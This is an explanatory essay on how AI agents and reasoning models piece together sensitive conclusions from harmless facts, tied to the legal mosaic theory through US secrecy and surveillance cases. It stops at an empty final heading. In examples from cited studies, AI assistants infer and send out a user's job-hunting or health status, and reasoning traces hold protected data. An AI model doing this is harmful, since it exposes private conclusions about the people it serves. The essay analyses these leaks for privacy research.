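# How Step-by-Step Reasoning Assembles Sensitive Conclusions from Harmless Facts

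## How harmless facts add up to a sensitive conclusion

Aggregation means combining separate pieces of information. Sometimes this lets someone infer a sensitive conclusion, which is a statement about a person or an organisation that they have reason to keep private and that none of the pieces reveals on its own. Intelligence agencies and courts have argued about this for some fifty years, and lawyers use the name mosaic theory for the argument that a collection of items can deserve protection even when no single item does. Language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, are a newer way to aggregate information. Many people now let these programs read their mail, calendars and accounts, and a program that reads all of these at once can connect them.

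*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an employee asks an AI assistant to process the week's expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on a bank statement and a matching lunch in the calendar. It also finds a contact card for Jason M., a recruiter at a competing firm, and a search for "non-compete validity", which concerns whether a contract can stop an employee from leaving for a rival. Together, these items suggest that the employee is job-hunting. The assistant puts this inference in the report and sends the report to the employee's manager. The request was ordinary, and nobody had tampered with the tools or tricked the assistant.

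An expense report hardly needs a search history, and a careful designer would have denied the assistant access to it. But in the test cases that Qiao and colleagues then built, every essential source contains both information the task requires and a fragment of the secret, so the assistant can't complete the task if any of these sources is withheld. The test cases are synthetic, so they don't show how often this problem occurs in real office work.

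### Three conditions

Qiao and colleagues turn the example into a definition. Let *S* be the conclusion, *I* the user's instruction, and *O* the set of items *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ that the assistant has seen. The case counts if three conditions hold:

1. *S* is sensitive. Health, money, legal trouble and job-seeking are typical subjects.
2. No single item supports *S*. For every item *o*ᵢ, (*I*, {*o*ᵢ}) ⊬ *S*.
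3. Some set of two or more items does support *S*. There is a subset *M* of *O*, with at least two members, such that (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S*.

In logic the sign ⊢ means "proves", but here it has a weaker meaning, that a language model applying a written rubric judges the items to support *S* with high confidence. A manual review of 30% of the cases matched the model's judgments 94% of the time. The definition therefore covers well-supported guesses as well as deductions. For example, an employee who has lunch with a recruiter and reads about non-compete clauses may only be helping a friend, but emailing the manager a guess that the employee plans to leave can do as much damage as if the guess were right.

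In compositional inference, no single item supports the conclusion, which distinguishes it from several other privacy problems. One of these is the leakage of memorised training data, as when a model repeats a telephone number from its training text. In that case, the whole secret already existed in one place. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data. Another 43.6% dealt with the exposure of users' chats, for instance through a breach at the provider. Papers on inferring personal traits from innocuous material made up 5.8%, and papers on aggregating scattered public information made up 0.2%, or two or three papers.

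Direct disclosure is simpler still. One source states the secret and the system passes it to the wrong person, as when a hospital's assistant reads out another patient's diagnosis. A filter may catch this because the secret is stated explicitly.

Attribute inference, which means working out a trait from material that does not state it, is closer to compositional inference, but it may need only one strong cue. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that write to hotels, airlines and colleagues on a user's behalf. One cue they list is a message that mentions carrying insulin on board, which indicates diabetes without naming it. Their main example is a hotel request for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Many medicines need a refrigerator and many people avoid sugar, so neither request alone points to diabetes, but together they do. By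 the three conditions, this case is compositional, even though both clues arrive in one message.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) would classify it differently, because it counts releases of information where Qiao and colleagues count items of evidence. The paper calls a disclosure inference if one response lets a reader deduce the attribute, and composition only if the deduction needs two or more responses. Both counts are useful, since counting evidence shows whether a fact reveals anything on its own, while counting responses shows whether someone checking a single response could notice the disclosure.

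Re-identification links anonymous or pseudonymous material to a named person, whereas the other inferences reveal something about a person. It also often works by combining facts, in which case the identity itself can be *S*. It can also be one step in a longer inference. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes an example in which one AI system matches customer numbers to names, another holds purchase records and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three learns that a customer called John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, and that his insurance records show no heart diagnosis. They can infer that John is probably monitoring himself for an undiagnosed heart problem. Linking his name to the purchases is re-identification, but the conclusion about his health also depends on what he bought and on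 the lack of a heart diagnosis in his insurance records.

### The arithmetic of weak clues

Clues that look negligible one at a time can be strong together because their effects multiply. Suppose 2% of the people at an imaginary firm of 10,000 are job-hunting. That makes 200 job-hunters and 9,800 others, or odds of 1 to 49. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among the job-hunters than among the rest. If 60% of job-hunters have a lunch with an outsider in their calendar, compared with 20% of the others, that clue has a ratio of 3. If 40% have a recruiter's card in their contacts, compared with 10%, the ratio is 4, and if 50% have searched for non-compete law, compared with 10%, it is 5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the starting odds are multiplied by each clue's ratio.

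| Clues known | Combined ratio | Chance of job-hunting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| Lunch | 3 | 6% |
| Card | 4 | 8% |
| Search | 5 | 9% |
| Lunch and card | 12 | 20% |
| Lunch and search | 15 | 23% |
| Card and search | 20 | 29% |
| All three | 60 | 55% |

Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 200 job-hunters, 24 show all three clues (200 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5). Of the 9,800 others, about 20 do (9,800 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). Someone with all three clues is therefore slightly more likely than not to be looking for a job. Adding up the separate increases would have given a figure below 19%.

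All this assumes that the clues are independent within each group. Among job-hunters, having the card must not change how likely the lunch is, and the same must hold among everybody else. Real clues are seldom independent. In the expense report, the restaurant charge and the calendar entry record the same lunch, so counting both would count one fact twice. The correct procedure multiplies by each clue's ratio *given the clues already counted*. If the lunch added nothing once the card was known, its ratio would be 1, and the total would be 29% instead of 55%.

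A shared innocent cause weakens the inference more. Suppose that 100 of the 9,800 work in personnel and that, as part of their job, they have lunch with outsiders, keep recruiters' cards and look up non-compete law. If each clue is still exactly as common overall as before, it is no weaker on its own, but about 115 people who are not job-hunting now show all three, up from 20. The chance that someone showing all three is job-hunting therefore falls to 17%.

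Dependence can also make two facts much stronger evidence together than multiplying their ratios would suggest. A lunch with an unfamiliar name means little on its own, and so does a recruiter's contact card that nobody has used. Much of the expense-report example's force comes from combining them, because the card identifies the person at lunch as a recruiter.

The definition also has a weakness, because whether a single item "supports" the conclusion depends on auxiliary knowledge, meaning what the reader already knows from elsewhere. A stranger starts at 2%. A manager who has just refused the employee a promotion might start at 20%, and for that manager the search alone raises the chance to 56%. The condition that no single item is enough therefore looks doubtful for the manager, though it still holds for the stranger. The result also depends on how much confidence the definition requires.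 A chance of 55% is not high confidence on most readings, but one more independent clue with a ratio of 5 would raise it to 86%.

### Models that write out their steps

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. It answers a question one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier words. An agent is a language model that can also take actions. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action such as opening a calendar, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done. The assistant that handled the expense report is an agent.

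A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Users first had to ask for these steps, but newer reasoning models produce them unprompted, as Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Chain Breaks*. Developers have a strong motive to encourage them. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using more computing power on intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. For the expense report, the steps might run like this: the charge matches the lunch; the lunch was with Jason M.; the contacts list Jason M. as a competitor's recruiter; the user has been reading about non-compete clauses; so the lunch may have been about a job.

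The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, and companies differ in who can read it. When Chen and colleagues compared providers in March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full trace to both users and developers. OpenAI and Google gave both groups a summary. Anthropic gave users a summary and developers the full text, while xAI gave users a summary and developers nothing. A trace that no user sees may still be stored in a log. A trace also doesn't record everything the model computed, so the absence of job-hunting from a trace is weak evidence that the model failed to make the connection.

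### Where the pieces come together

The facts can be combined in the model's answer, in its reasoning trace, or by an outsider who collects what the model has disclosed. The expense report is an example of the first, and in tests by Qiao and colleagues, six models disclosed a conclusion of this sort in 88.6% of cases on average. Somebody could at least stop a conclusion that is stated in the answer, but it is hard to decide whether to. A rule about which sources the assistant may open would allow each one, because each is harmless on its own. A filter on the answer can detect a sentence about job-seeking, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether the task called for it, as a message to the employee's own career adviser might.

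A model can also reach a sensitive conclusion in its trace and then leave it out of its answer. Qiao and colleagues found the conclusion only in the trace in 11% of 4,000 pairs of traces and answers. Traces may not be hidden or safe, although people often presume they are, as Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leaky Thoughts*. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models confidential records and instructions to protect them. Depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Those models were restating records rather than combining clues, so the figures don't measure how often models piece together sensitive conclusions. They do show that a trace can contain protected information even when the answer does not. Any remedy therefore has to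 cover what the model writes in its trace, who can read the trace, and how long anyone keeps it.

An outside observer may draw the sensitive conclusion without the model ever stating it, as the hotel can when it receives the request for a refrigerator and a low-sugar breakfast. Huang and colleagues measured this by having a second model play the recipient and guess the sensitive trait. When told to respect privacy, three leading models named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient, allowed three guesses, could still infer it in 16.2% to 25.2%. These figures exclude lucky guesses, which the researchers estimated from replies by assistants that had no sensitive information. However, they count a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the trait. A search for forbidden words would flag almost none of these messages. Checking what a reader could infer might catch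 some, because the clues appear in the same message.

Search queries scatter the clues further. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that researches questions using both a company's private documents and the public web. An observer, such as the search provider or a browser extension, sees the agent's web queries in order, but not the documents, the chain of thought or the answer. In the paper's example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a grocer called Lee's Market, then moves to a new question with a query that contains the figure 15%. No single query reveals that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15%, but an observer can infer it from the order of the queries, because the agent stopped looking for a growth rate and started using one.

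John's case is harder still, because none of the systems involved holds the secret. The research agent had read the private figure before revealing it, and could in principle have identified it as something to protect. Each of the three systems that answered questions about John held one table and gave a true, unremarkable answer from it. Patil and colleagues describe the secret as a function of what the questioner knew at the start and everything the questioner has since asked and heard. None of the three systems can see all of that, so inspecting any one reply more closely would not help. A safeguard against this kind of assembly has to track what the other systems have already released and estimate what the questioner knows from elsewhere.

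## The case for protecting combinations: state secrets and surveillance law

American intelligence agencies have told courts since the early 1970s that they, unlike judges, can tell what a harmless fact would add to what an adversary already knows. The courts mostly agreed, and their reasoning became known as the mosaic theory. Judges later applied much the same reasoning to the police, who can learn things from a month of someone's movements that they couldn't learn from any single trip.

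### Secrets that an adversary could piece together

Victor Marchetti worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he signed an agreement not to disclose classified information without permission. After leaving, he published a novel about a "National Intelligence Agency", criticised the CIA in *The Nation*, and sent an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The government sued to stop him from revealing secrets. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that he had to submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it.

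The trial judge's order had covered anything Marchetti wrote about intelligence, including fiction. The appeals court narrowed it to classified information that was not already public, and gave the agency at most thirty days to respond. Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court, but the judge would consider only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, leaving the executive to decide whether it deserved to be classified.

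Chief Judge Haynsworth based this limit partly on the president's constitutional responsibility for defence and foreign relations. His practical reason was that the importance of one item often depends on many others, so "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to somebody who sees the whole scene. A judge reading the disputed passage would not know what other information it fitted with, but the agency would. Judge Craven agreed with the result but not the flat rule. He would have presumed every classification reasonable but let an author overturn one with clear and convincing evidence that it was arbitrary.

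Haynsworth's argument is a good reason to doubt a judge who thinks a detail is harmless, but a weaker reason to trust an agency that thinks a detail is dangerous, because agencies can withhold too much. The government first ordered 339 deletions from Marchetti's next book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, and reduced them to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the book. The agency therefore gave up about half of its demands before any judge ruled on them.

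Six years later, the same reasoning defeated a lawsuit over surveillance in the D.C. Circuit, *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). The plaintiffs were 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, had intercepted their international cables and calls without a warrant. Much about the NSA's programmes was already public. In one, MINARET, the agency searched intercepted signals for names on watchlists, which over time included about 1,200 Americans. In another, SHAMROCK, it processed all telegraph traffic entering or leaving the country, with the cable companies' help.

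The plaintiffs wanted the government to say whether the NSA had acquired their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny it and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would endanger national security. The plaintiffs replied that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about how the NSA worked.

Judge Robb called this naive. He explained that a foreign government would know which circuits had carried its messages to each plaintiff. If it had contacted several of them, it could compare the plaintiffs whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages it had not, and work out which circuits the NSA was monitoring. Suppose a foreign ministry had cabled two plaintiffs over one route and telephoned a third over another. If the NSA admitted acquiring the first two plaintiffs' messages and denied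 acquiring the third's, the ministry might abandon the first route and keep using the second. A denial would be as useful to the ministry as an admission, so the government had reason to stay silent about every plaintiff, including any whose messages it had never acquired.

Robb compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which an analyst fits together thousands of innocuous pieces, and he quoted the passage from *Marchetti* about trivial items. He held that courts owe the executive "utmost deference" on military secrets and need only find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose them. The courts still reviewed the Secretary's claim. The trial judge had examined secret affidavits and heard secret testimony, and the appeals judges reviewed this material themselves before upholding the privilege for both programmes. The plaintiffs' claims failed because they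 could not prove that anyone had intercepted their communications.

The case for secrecy was weaker for SHAMROCK than for MINARET. The trial judge had thought that, after Congress's public hearings on SHAMROCK, admitting that the programme had captured a particular telegram would reveal nothing that still needed protection. The government answered that the NSA had edited its reports to hide which programme a message came from, and had destroyed the originals. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, thought his colleagues had accepted too much on trust. In his view, they had never weighed the plaintiffs' need for the evidence, and had turned a rule of evidence into a shield for surveillance that might be unconstitutional. He noted that someone who requested the same records under the Freedom of Information Act out of curiosity would get a more searching review than people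 suing over their own rights.

That Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions, and one such request brought the mosaic argument before the Supreme Court. Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA had paid universities and other institutions for research on brainwashing and interrogation, under the code name MKULTRA. In 1977 two people asked who had done the work. According to an earlier appeal, *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*, the agency released some names but withheld those of 21 institutions that had not agreed to disclosure and of all 185 individual researchers.

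In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold both lists. A statute made the director responsible for protecting intelligence sources, and the Court read "sources" broadly enough to include the researchers. Withholding the institutions' names was harder to justify, because a university's name alone identifies no one. But the government argued that the director must also withhold apparently innocuous facts that would let an observer infer a source. The Court agreed, because someone who knew the project well could deduce who had done the research from where it took place. For example, a department may have only one specialist in a given drug, whom an observer could identify from published papers.

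*Sims* extended the argument beyond classified information. The CIA had declassified the material years earlier, according to a later Justice Department summary, so the agency relied on its duty to protect sources. Under the decision, judges could ask whether the director's inference was reasonable, but the director knew far more than they did about what an outsider might already have. The legal scholar David Pozen has since criticised how little this leaves for courts to check.

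### Classifying a compilation

The executive branch has written the idea into its secrecy rules. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which was still in force in 2025, governs the classification of national security information. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and is not otherwise revealed in the individual items. Those standards require an authorised official to judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and to be able to identify or describe the damage. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

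At an imaginary air base, for instance, the fuel deliveries, hotel bookings for visiting crews and dates of a road closure might each be unclassified, but officials could classify a file listing all three because it shows when an operation will begin. The rule closely matches the three conditions that Qiao and colleagues set for AI assistants, except that the order replaces "sensitive" with a test of damage to national security.

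Classification by compilation protects the compiled file but not the separate records in it. The fuel records stay unclassified, so an outsider who gets them from one office and the hotel bookings from another can rebuild the file without seeing it. *Sims* closed this gap by letting the agency withhold a single item. That protects the secret better, but the public loses a fact that is harmless in the hands of almost everyone who might want it. The order also applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it can't stop a resident of the nearest town from counting fuel lorries.

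### The same reasoning against the state

People outside government also have secrets, and much of the information that could reveal them is public. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for the criminal history of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept criminal histories (rap sheets) on more than 24 million people. It had compiled them from the reports of police forces and courts around the country, where anyone could go and ask for many of the underlying records.

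The journalists argued that facts already on the public record could hardly be private. All nine justices agreed that the FBI could refuse, though two objected to the breadth of the majority's rule. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, contrasted records scattered among courthouses and police stations with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Finding the scattered records took a diligent search, which kept most people's old arrests hidden from most people who might ask about them. Stevens called this protection practical obscurity. The Court treated it as a legal interest in its own right, so compiling public facts could invade someone's privacy even though publishing any one of them would not.

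Practical obscurity had also limited the police, since following a suspect around the clock takes several officers and a lot of overtime. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed officers to use a radio beeper while they tailed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because anyone on the road could have seen the car pass. By the 2000s police could leave a satellite tracker running on a car. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a judge's warrant, but it applies only if their conduct counts as a search. Courts usually ask whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

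In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), officers had tracked the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing in cocaine, for 28 days. The appeals court in Washington held that this was a search, even though every trip had taken place on public roads. Judge Ginsburg reasoned that Jones had not in fact exposed the whole pattern of his trips to the public, because a passer-by might see one trip, but the chance that any stranger would watch all of them for a month was practically nil. Ginsburg also held that exposing each trip did not legally amount to exposing the pattern, because the pattern revealed things that the individual trips did not, such as what Jones did repeatedly, what he never did, and which visits were connected. His example was a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop selling baby supplies.

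Ginsburg cited both *Reporters Committee* and *Sims* for the principle. The Fourth Circuit had written the sentence about trivial items to explain why judges should defer to the CIA, but now it helped justify restraining the police. In the secrecy cases, judges had deferred to the agency's account of what a combination would reveal, while in *Maynard* the judges decided that for themselves.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority ruled for Jones on the narrower ground that officers had trespassed on his car by attaching the tracker. But five justices accepted in separate opinions that long-term tracking could itself be a search. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that close surveillance over a long period had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people had come to expect that the police would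 not do it. He did not say how long tracking had to last to become a search, only that four weeks was surely enough. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can infer their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will. She also doubted that short-term tracking was harmless, since even one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic reveals a lot about a person.

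*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned these separate opinions into a holding. While investigating a series of robberies, the police had obtained phone-company records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his location an average of 101 times a day, but only to within a sector that covered from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The government argued that such coarse data could not reveal much. The majority answered that investigators could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of his movements, and that the Fourth Amendment applied even though the revealing part was an inference. It held that getting seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether getting records for a shorter period might not be.

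*Carpenter* also limited the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a business. The Supreme Court developed that doctrine in the 1970s in cases about cheques held by a bank and lists of dialled telephone numbers. Chief Justice Roberts thought a continuous record of someone's whereabouts was a different kind of information, and that people don't really choose to share it, since modern life practically requires a phone.

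### Two hours of location data

A robbery in Virginia raised the question *Carpenter* left open. In May 2019 a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian. Witnesses and cameras showed where he had come from and that he seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but little else. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones near a given place at a given time. Google first supplied anonymous tracks for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. Officers compared these with what they knew about the robbery and chose nine users. Google then supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the 150-metre circle. Officers narrowed the nine to three, and Google gave them the three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie.

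Anonymity protected these users very little because the police already had other information from the witnesses and cameras. The longer tracks also revealed a good deal about people who had merely been nearby, including their trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that acquiring even two hours of this data was a search. The government had argued that so short a record reveals little, since "a single stop at a doctor's office" doesn't show why the person went. In mosaic theory terms, it was arguing that the police had acquired too few facts to combine into a revealing whole.

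Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected this. She repeated Sotomayor's point that some single visits are private enough on their own, and added that police can use location data to see who visits exactly those places. More fundamentally, she wrote, the government has never had to learn a certain amount before the Fourth Amendment applies. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. Google's service logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. If the police can choose any two hours from a record like that, she argued, the short extract is more a convenience for them than a limit on their power.

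The ruling in *Chatrie* protects people more than the mosaic theory would have, mostly without relying on it. Under *Maynard*, tracking became a search only when it accumulated many journeys, whereas under *Chatrie* a single reading of a phone's location appears to be enough. Aggregation still matters to Kagan's last argument, but she is referring to all the data the company holds, whatever part of it the police take. This avoids the problem of deciding how much tracking is too much, which had troubled the theory from the start and which the legal scholar Orin Kerr had pressed against it. Kagan asked whether, if taking six hours of data were not a search, an officer could take one six-hour block in the morning and a second that began half an hour after the first ended.

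Alito dissented and again defended the line based on duration that he had supported in *Jones*. He wrote that two hours around a credit union fell far short of the whole of a person's movements, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. He also asked why location should get this protection when bank records do not. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a donation to a church, and he listed Amazon purchases, Google searches and payments on Venmo, a money-transfer app, as records that together can be just as revealing. He predicted that the ruling would "send seismic waves" through the law. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers that prediction overblown and describes the ruling as mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removes the time limit.

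Alito's comparison shows how much aggregation the law still allows. In the expense-report example, the lunch in the calendar is probably protected, because Kagan likened location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. But the restaurant charge is a bank record, and the old rule for bank records still applies, so police could obtain a year of charges without a warrant and infer a great deal from them.

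*Chatrie* also left open whether this particular geofence warrant was valid, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the warrant's second and third stages were invalid because, in her view, they lacked a proper basis in probable cause and a specific enough description. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but since July 2025 it has stored location history on users' devices and says it can no longer answer them.

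### Data the government can buy

These cases concern information that the government demands, but it can also buy information. Data brokers sell records from phone apps, cars and websites to advertisers, insurers and anyone else who pays, including intelligence agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it purchased.

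Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, asked a panel of senior advisers to examine the practice. Her office released their report in June 2023, about a year and a half after they finished it. The advisers wrote that purchased data was valuable for intelligence, and they did not recommend giving it up. But they also wrote that it could reveal people's personal attributes, private behaviour, social connections and speech, and that buyers could often identify individuals in supposedly anonymous records. An agency could, for example, use phone locations or advertising records to identify everyone who had attended a protest. The panel observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices and log their reading and most of their social contacts, but that consumer technology had produced much the same result without compulsion.

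Agencies had generally treated such data as publicly available and therefore not very sensitive. The panel thought that assumption no longer held given the volume and detail now on sale, just as the idea that a public record is public wherever it is kept had failed for the rap sheets. It advised the agencies to catalogue what they were buying, adopt common standards for it, and write stricter guidance for the most sensitive kinds. The panel described the data's power over ordinary citizens in terms that a civil liberties group could have used. That admission carries particular weight because the advisers were writing for the agencies that use the data, and it went against their interest.

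The panel also warned that foreign adversaries could buy much of the same data. The Justice Department has since acted on that concern with a rule, in effect since April 2025, that restricts sales of bulk personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. The department's explanation of the rule matches the mosaic theory, except that AI does the work of Robb's analyst. It wrote that these countries could use AI on several unrelated datasets to find Americans whose links to the federal government no single dataset would show, and then target them for espionage or blackmail.

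Because of that concern, the rule covers precise location data from more than 1,000 American devices even if the seller has removed the names, and it adds up all sales between the same two parties over twelve months. A broker therefore can't stay under the limit by selling the data in small batches. But the rule counts different brokers' sales to the same buyer separately, even though the buyer can combine the data.

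### Who does the combining

All these arguments assume that somebody is able and willing to put the pieces together. In the secrecy cases that person was hypothetical. Robb imagined a "sophisticated intelligence analyst", the justices in *Sims* imagined a knowledgeable observer, and neither court required evidence that a foreign service had ever drawn the inference. This was a sensible precaution against rivals who employed thousands of people for the purpose and were unlikely to reveal their successes. In the surveillance cases, the government had already put the pieces together. The FBI had compiled the rap sheets, and prosecutors had used the tracking records to build their cases.

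Secrecy law is based on the assumption that a determined enemy can combine scattered facts, while practical obscurity depends on this being too much trouble for nearly everybody else. Both can be true while skill and patience are scarce. If combining facts becomes easy, the agencies' argument gets stronger, because many more people can do what only a foreign intelligence service could do before. But the people named in the old court files lose their protection, which came only from how much work it took to search every courthouse.

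## The case that aggregation claims have no limit

Critics of the mosaic theory object to its use as an argument for withholding information, because officials can say of almost any fact that it might be the one somebody still needs to work out a secret. Few of these critics deny that harmless facts can add up to a secret, and Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls that idea uncontroversial as a statement about the world. Charles Davis, who has studied government secrecy for twenty years, told Defense Media Network that the theory was a rationale without limits, though he accepted that it was sometimes justified.

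### Claims that nobody can disprove

David Pozen's 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, was the first detailed study of the doctrine. After the court rulings of the 1970s, President Reagan's 1982 order let officials classify information that was dangerous only in the context of other information, and the Supreme Court endorsed similar reasoning in *Sims* in 1985. The law then hardly changed until the attacks of 11 September 2001, when agencies began to press the theory harder. In one case, civil liberties groups asked for the names of people detained during the investigation of the attacks. The government replied that a full list could show terrorist groups how the investigation was going, and in 2003 the appeals court in Washington accepted that argument.

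Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies could apply it in ways nobody could disprove. Suppose an agency tells a judge that some adversary with some other facts could use a document to work out a secret. To refute this, the requester would have to show that no such adversary and no such facts exist. Pozen found only one court in more than thirty years that had rejected a mosaic claim in a Freedom of Information Act case. Agencies may have brought only their better claims to court, which would partly explain this record. But judges who defer to the agency on what the other facts are can't tell a good claim from a bad one, so the record is weak evidence of how many claims were sound.

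Pozen also thought the theory fit poorly with the Act. The Act presumes disclosure, puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the agency, and requires it to release the harmless parts of a record that also contains secrets. An agency making a broad mosaic claim wants to withhold those harmless parts.

He proposed that judges scrutinise mosaic claims more closely than precedent required. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he cited as a model a court that had analysed such a claim itself and then ordered the records released. That court scrutinised the claim more closely than the judges in *Halkin* did.

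The analysis takes time and expertise that many judges lack. Perlin (2020) describes a lawsuit in which *The Washington Post* sought 2,000 documents about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. Perlin's proposals include special masters, outsiders whom a judge appoints to help with a case, and a probability requirement, which would stop agencies from relying on the mere possibility of harm.

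Defenders of deference argue that an agency can't explain which secret a document would expose without exposing it. That is true in open court, but judges can read the explanation in private, as they did in *Halkin*. Defenders also argue that the agency often doesn't know what its adversaries have already collected, so it can't list the other pieces. This argument is harder to answer, but it also weakens the case for deference, which rests on the agency knowing more than the judge. If both are guessing about what the adversary has, the agency can at least state its guess and its reasons.

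Courts still defer a great deal. The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, which had lost such a case, complained in a 2025 filing that the D.C. Circuit had let five departments and agencies refuse to confirm or deny that they held any relevant records, without even searching for them.

### The magazine that said it had used public sources

In 1979, the government tested the theory against a publisher that, unlike Marchetti, had never promised secrecy. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. The department replied that much of it was secret by law and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

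In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued that it could censor even public-domain information if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the country. The magazine answered that everything in the article was already public and that any diligent person could find it. It added that foreign governments either had the same information or could get it.

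Judge Warren sided with the government and barred publication of the disputed technical parts. He found that the article contained important ideas that were not public. He also found that some of the restricted material had appeared in scattered public sources, but that Morland's account was more complete and accurate than anything yet published. He wrote that recognising what was relevant and asking the right questions had taken skill. He did not think the article would let just anyone build a bomb, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

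This claim was more specific than most agencies make, because Warren named both the harm, which was a saving of time, and who would benefit. But his ruling mixed two arguments. If the article contained a secret that appeared nowhere in public, the case was about ordinary disclosure and the mosaic theory was unnecessary. If Morland had worked everything out from public sources, the theory applied, but so did the magazine's reply that a foreign weapons laboratory could do what a freelance writer had done. The public version of his opinion doesn't separate the ideas Morland found from those he inferred. Warren declined a suggestion to appoint a panel of experts to advise the court on the danger, because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had from both sides.

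Warren ultimately relied on what he called the disparity of risk. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct it, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning is troubling because it works at almost any probability. If the feared outcome is bad enough, a one in a million chance of causing it can outweigh a certain loss of free speech. Warren never estimated the chance, a gap that Perlin's probability requirement would address.

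Warren offered to send the dispute to five mediators, but the editors refused to compromise over their right to publish, as The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported at the time. The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court could rule, other newspapers published the secret information and the government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

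The publications elsewhere show how little an order against one publisher achieves when other people can get the same material. They don't prove that the article was harmless or that Morland had used only public sources. The injunction delayed the article by about seven months and drew a great deal of attention to its subject. Because the case ended without a ruling on appeal, no higher court decided whether the government may stop someone from publishing a combination of public facts.

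### How much watching makes a search

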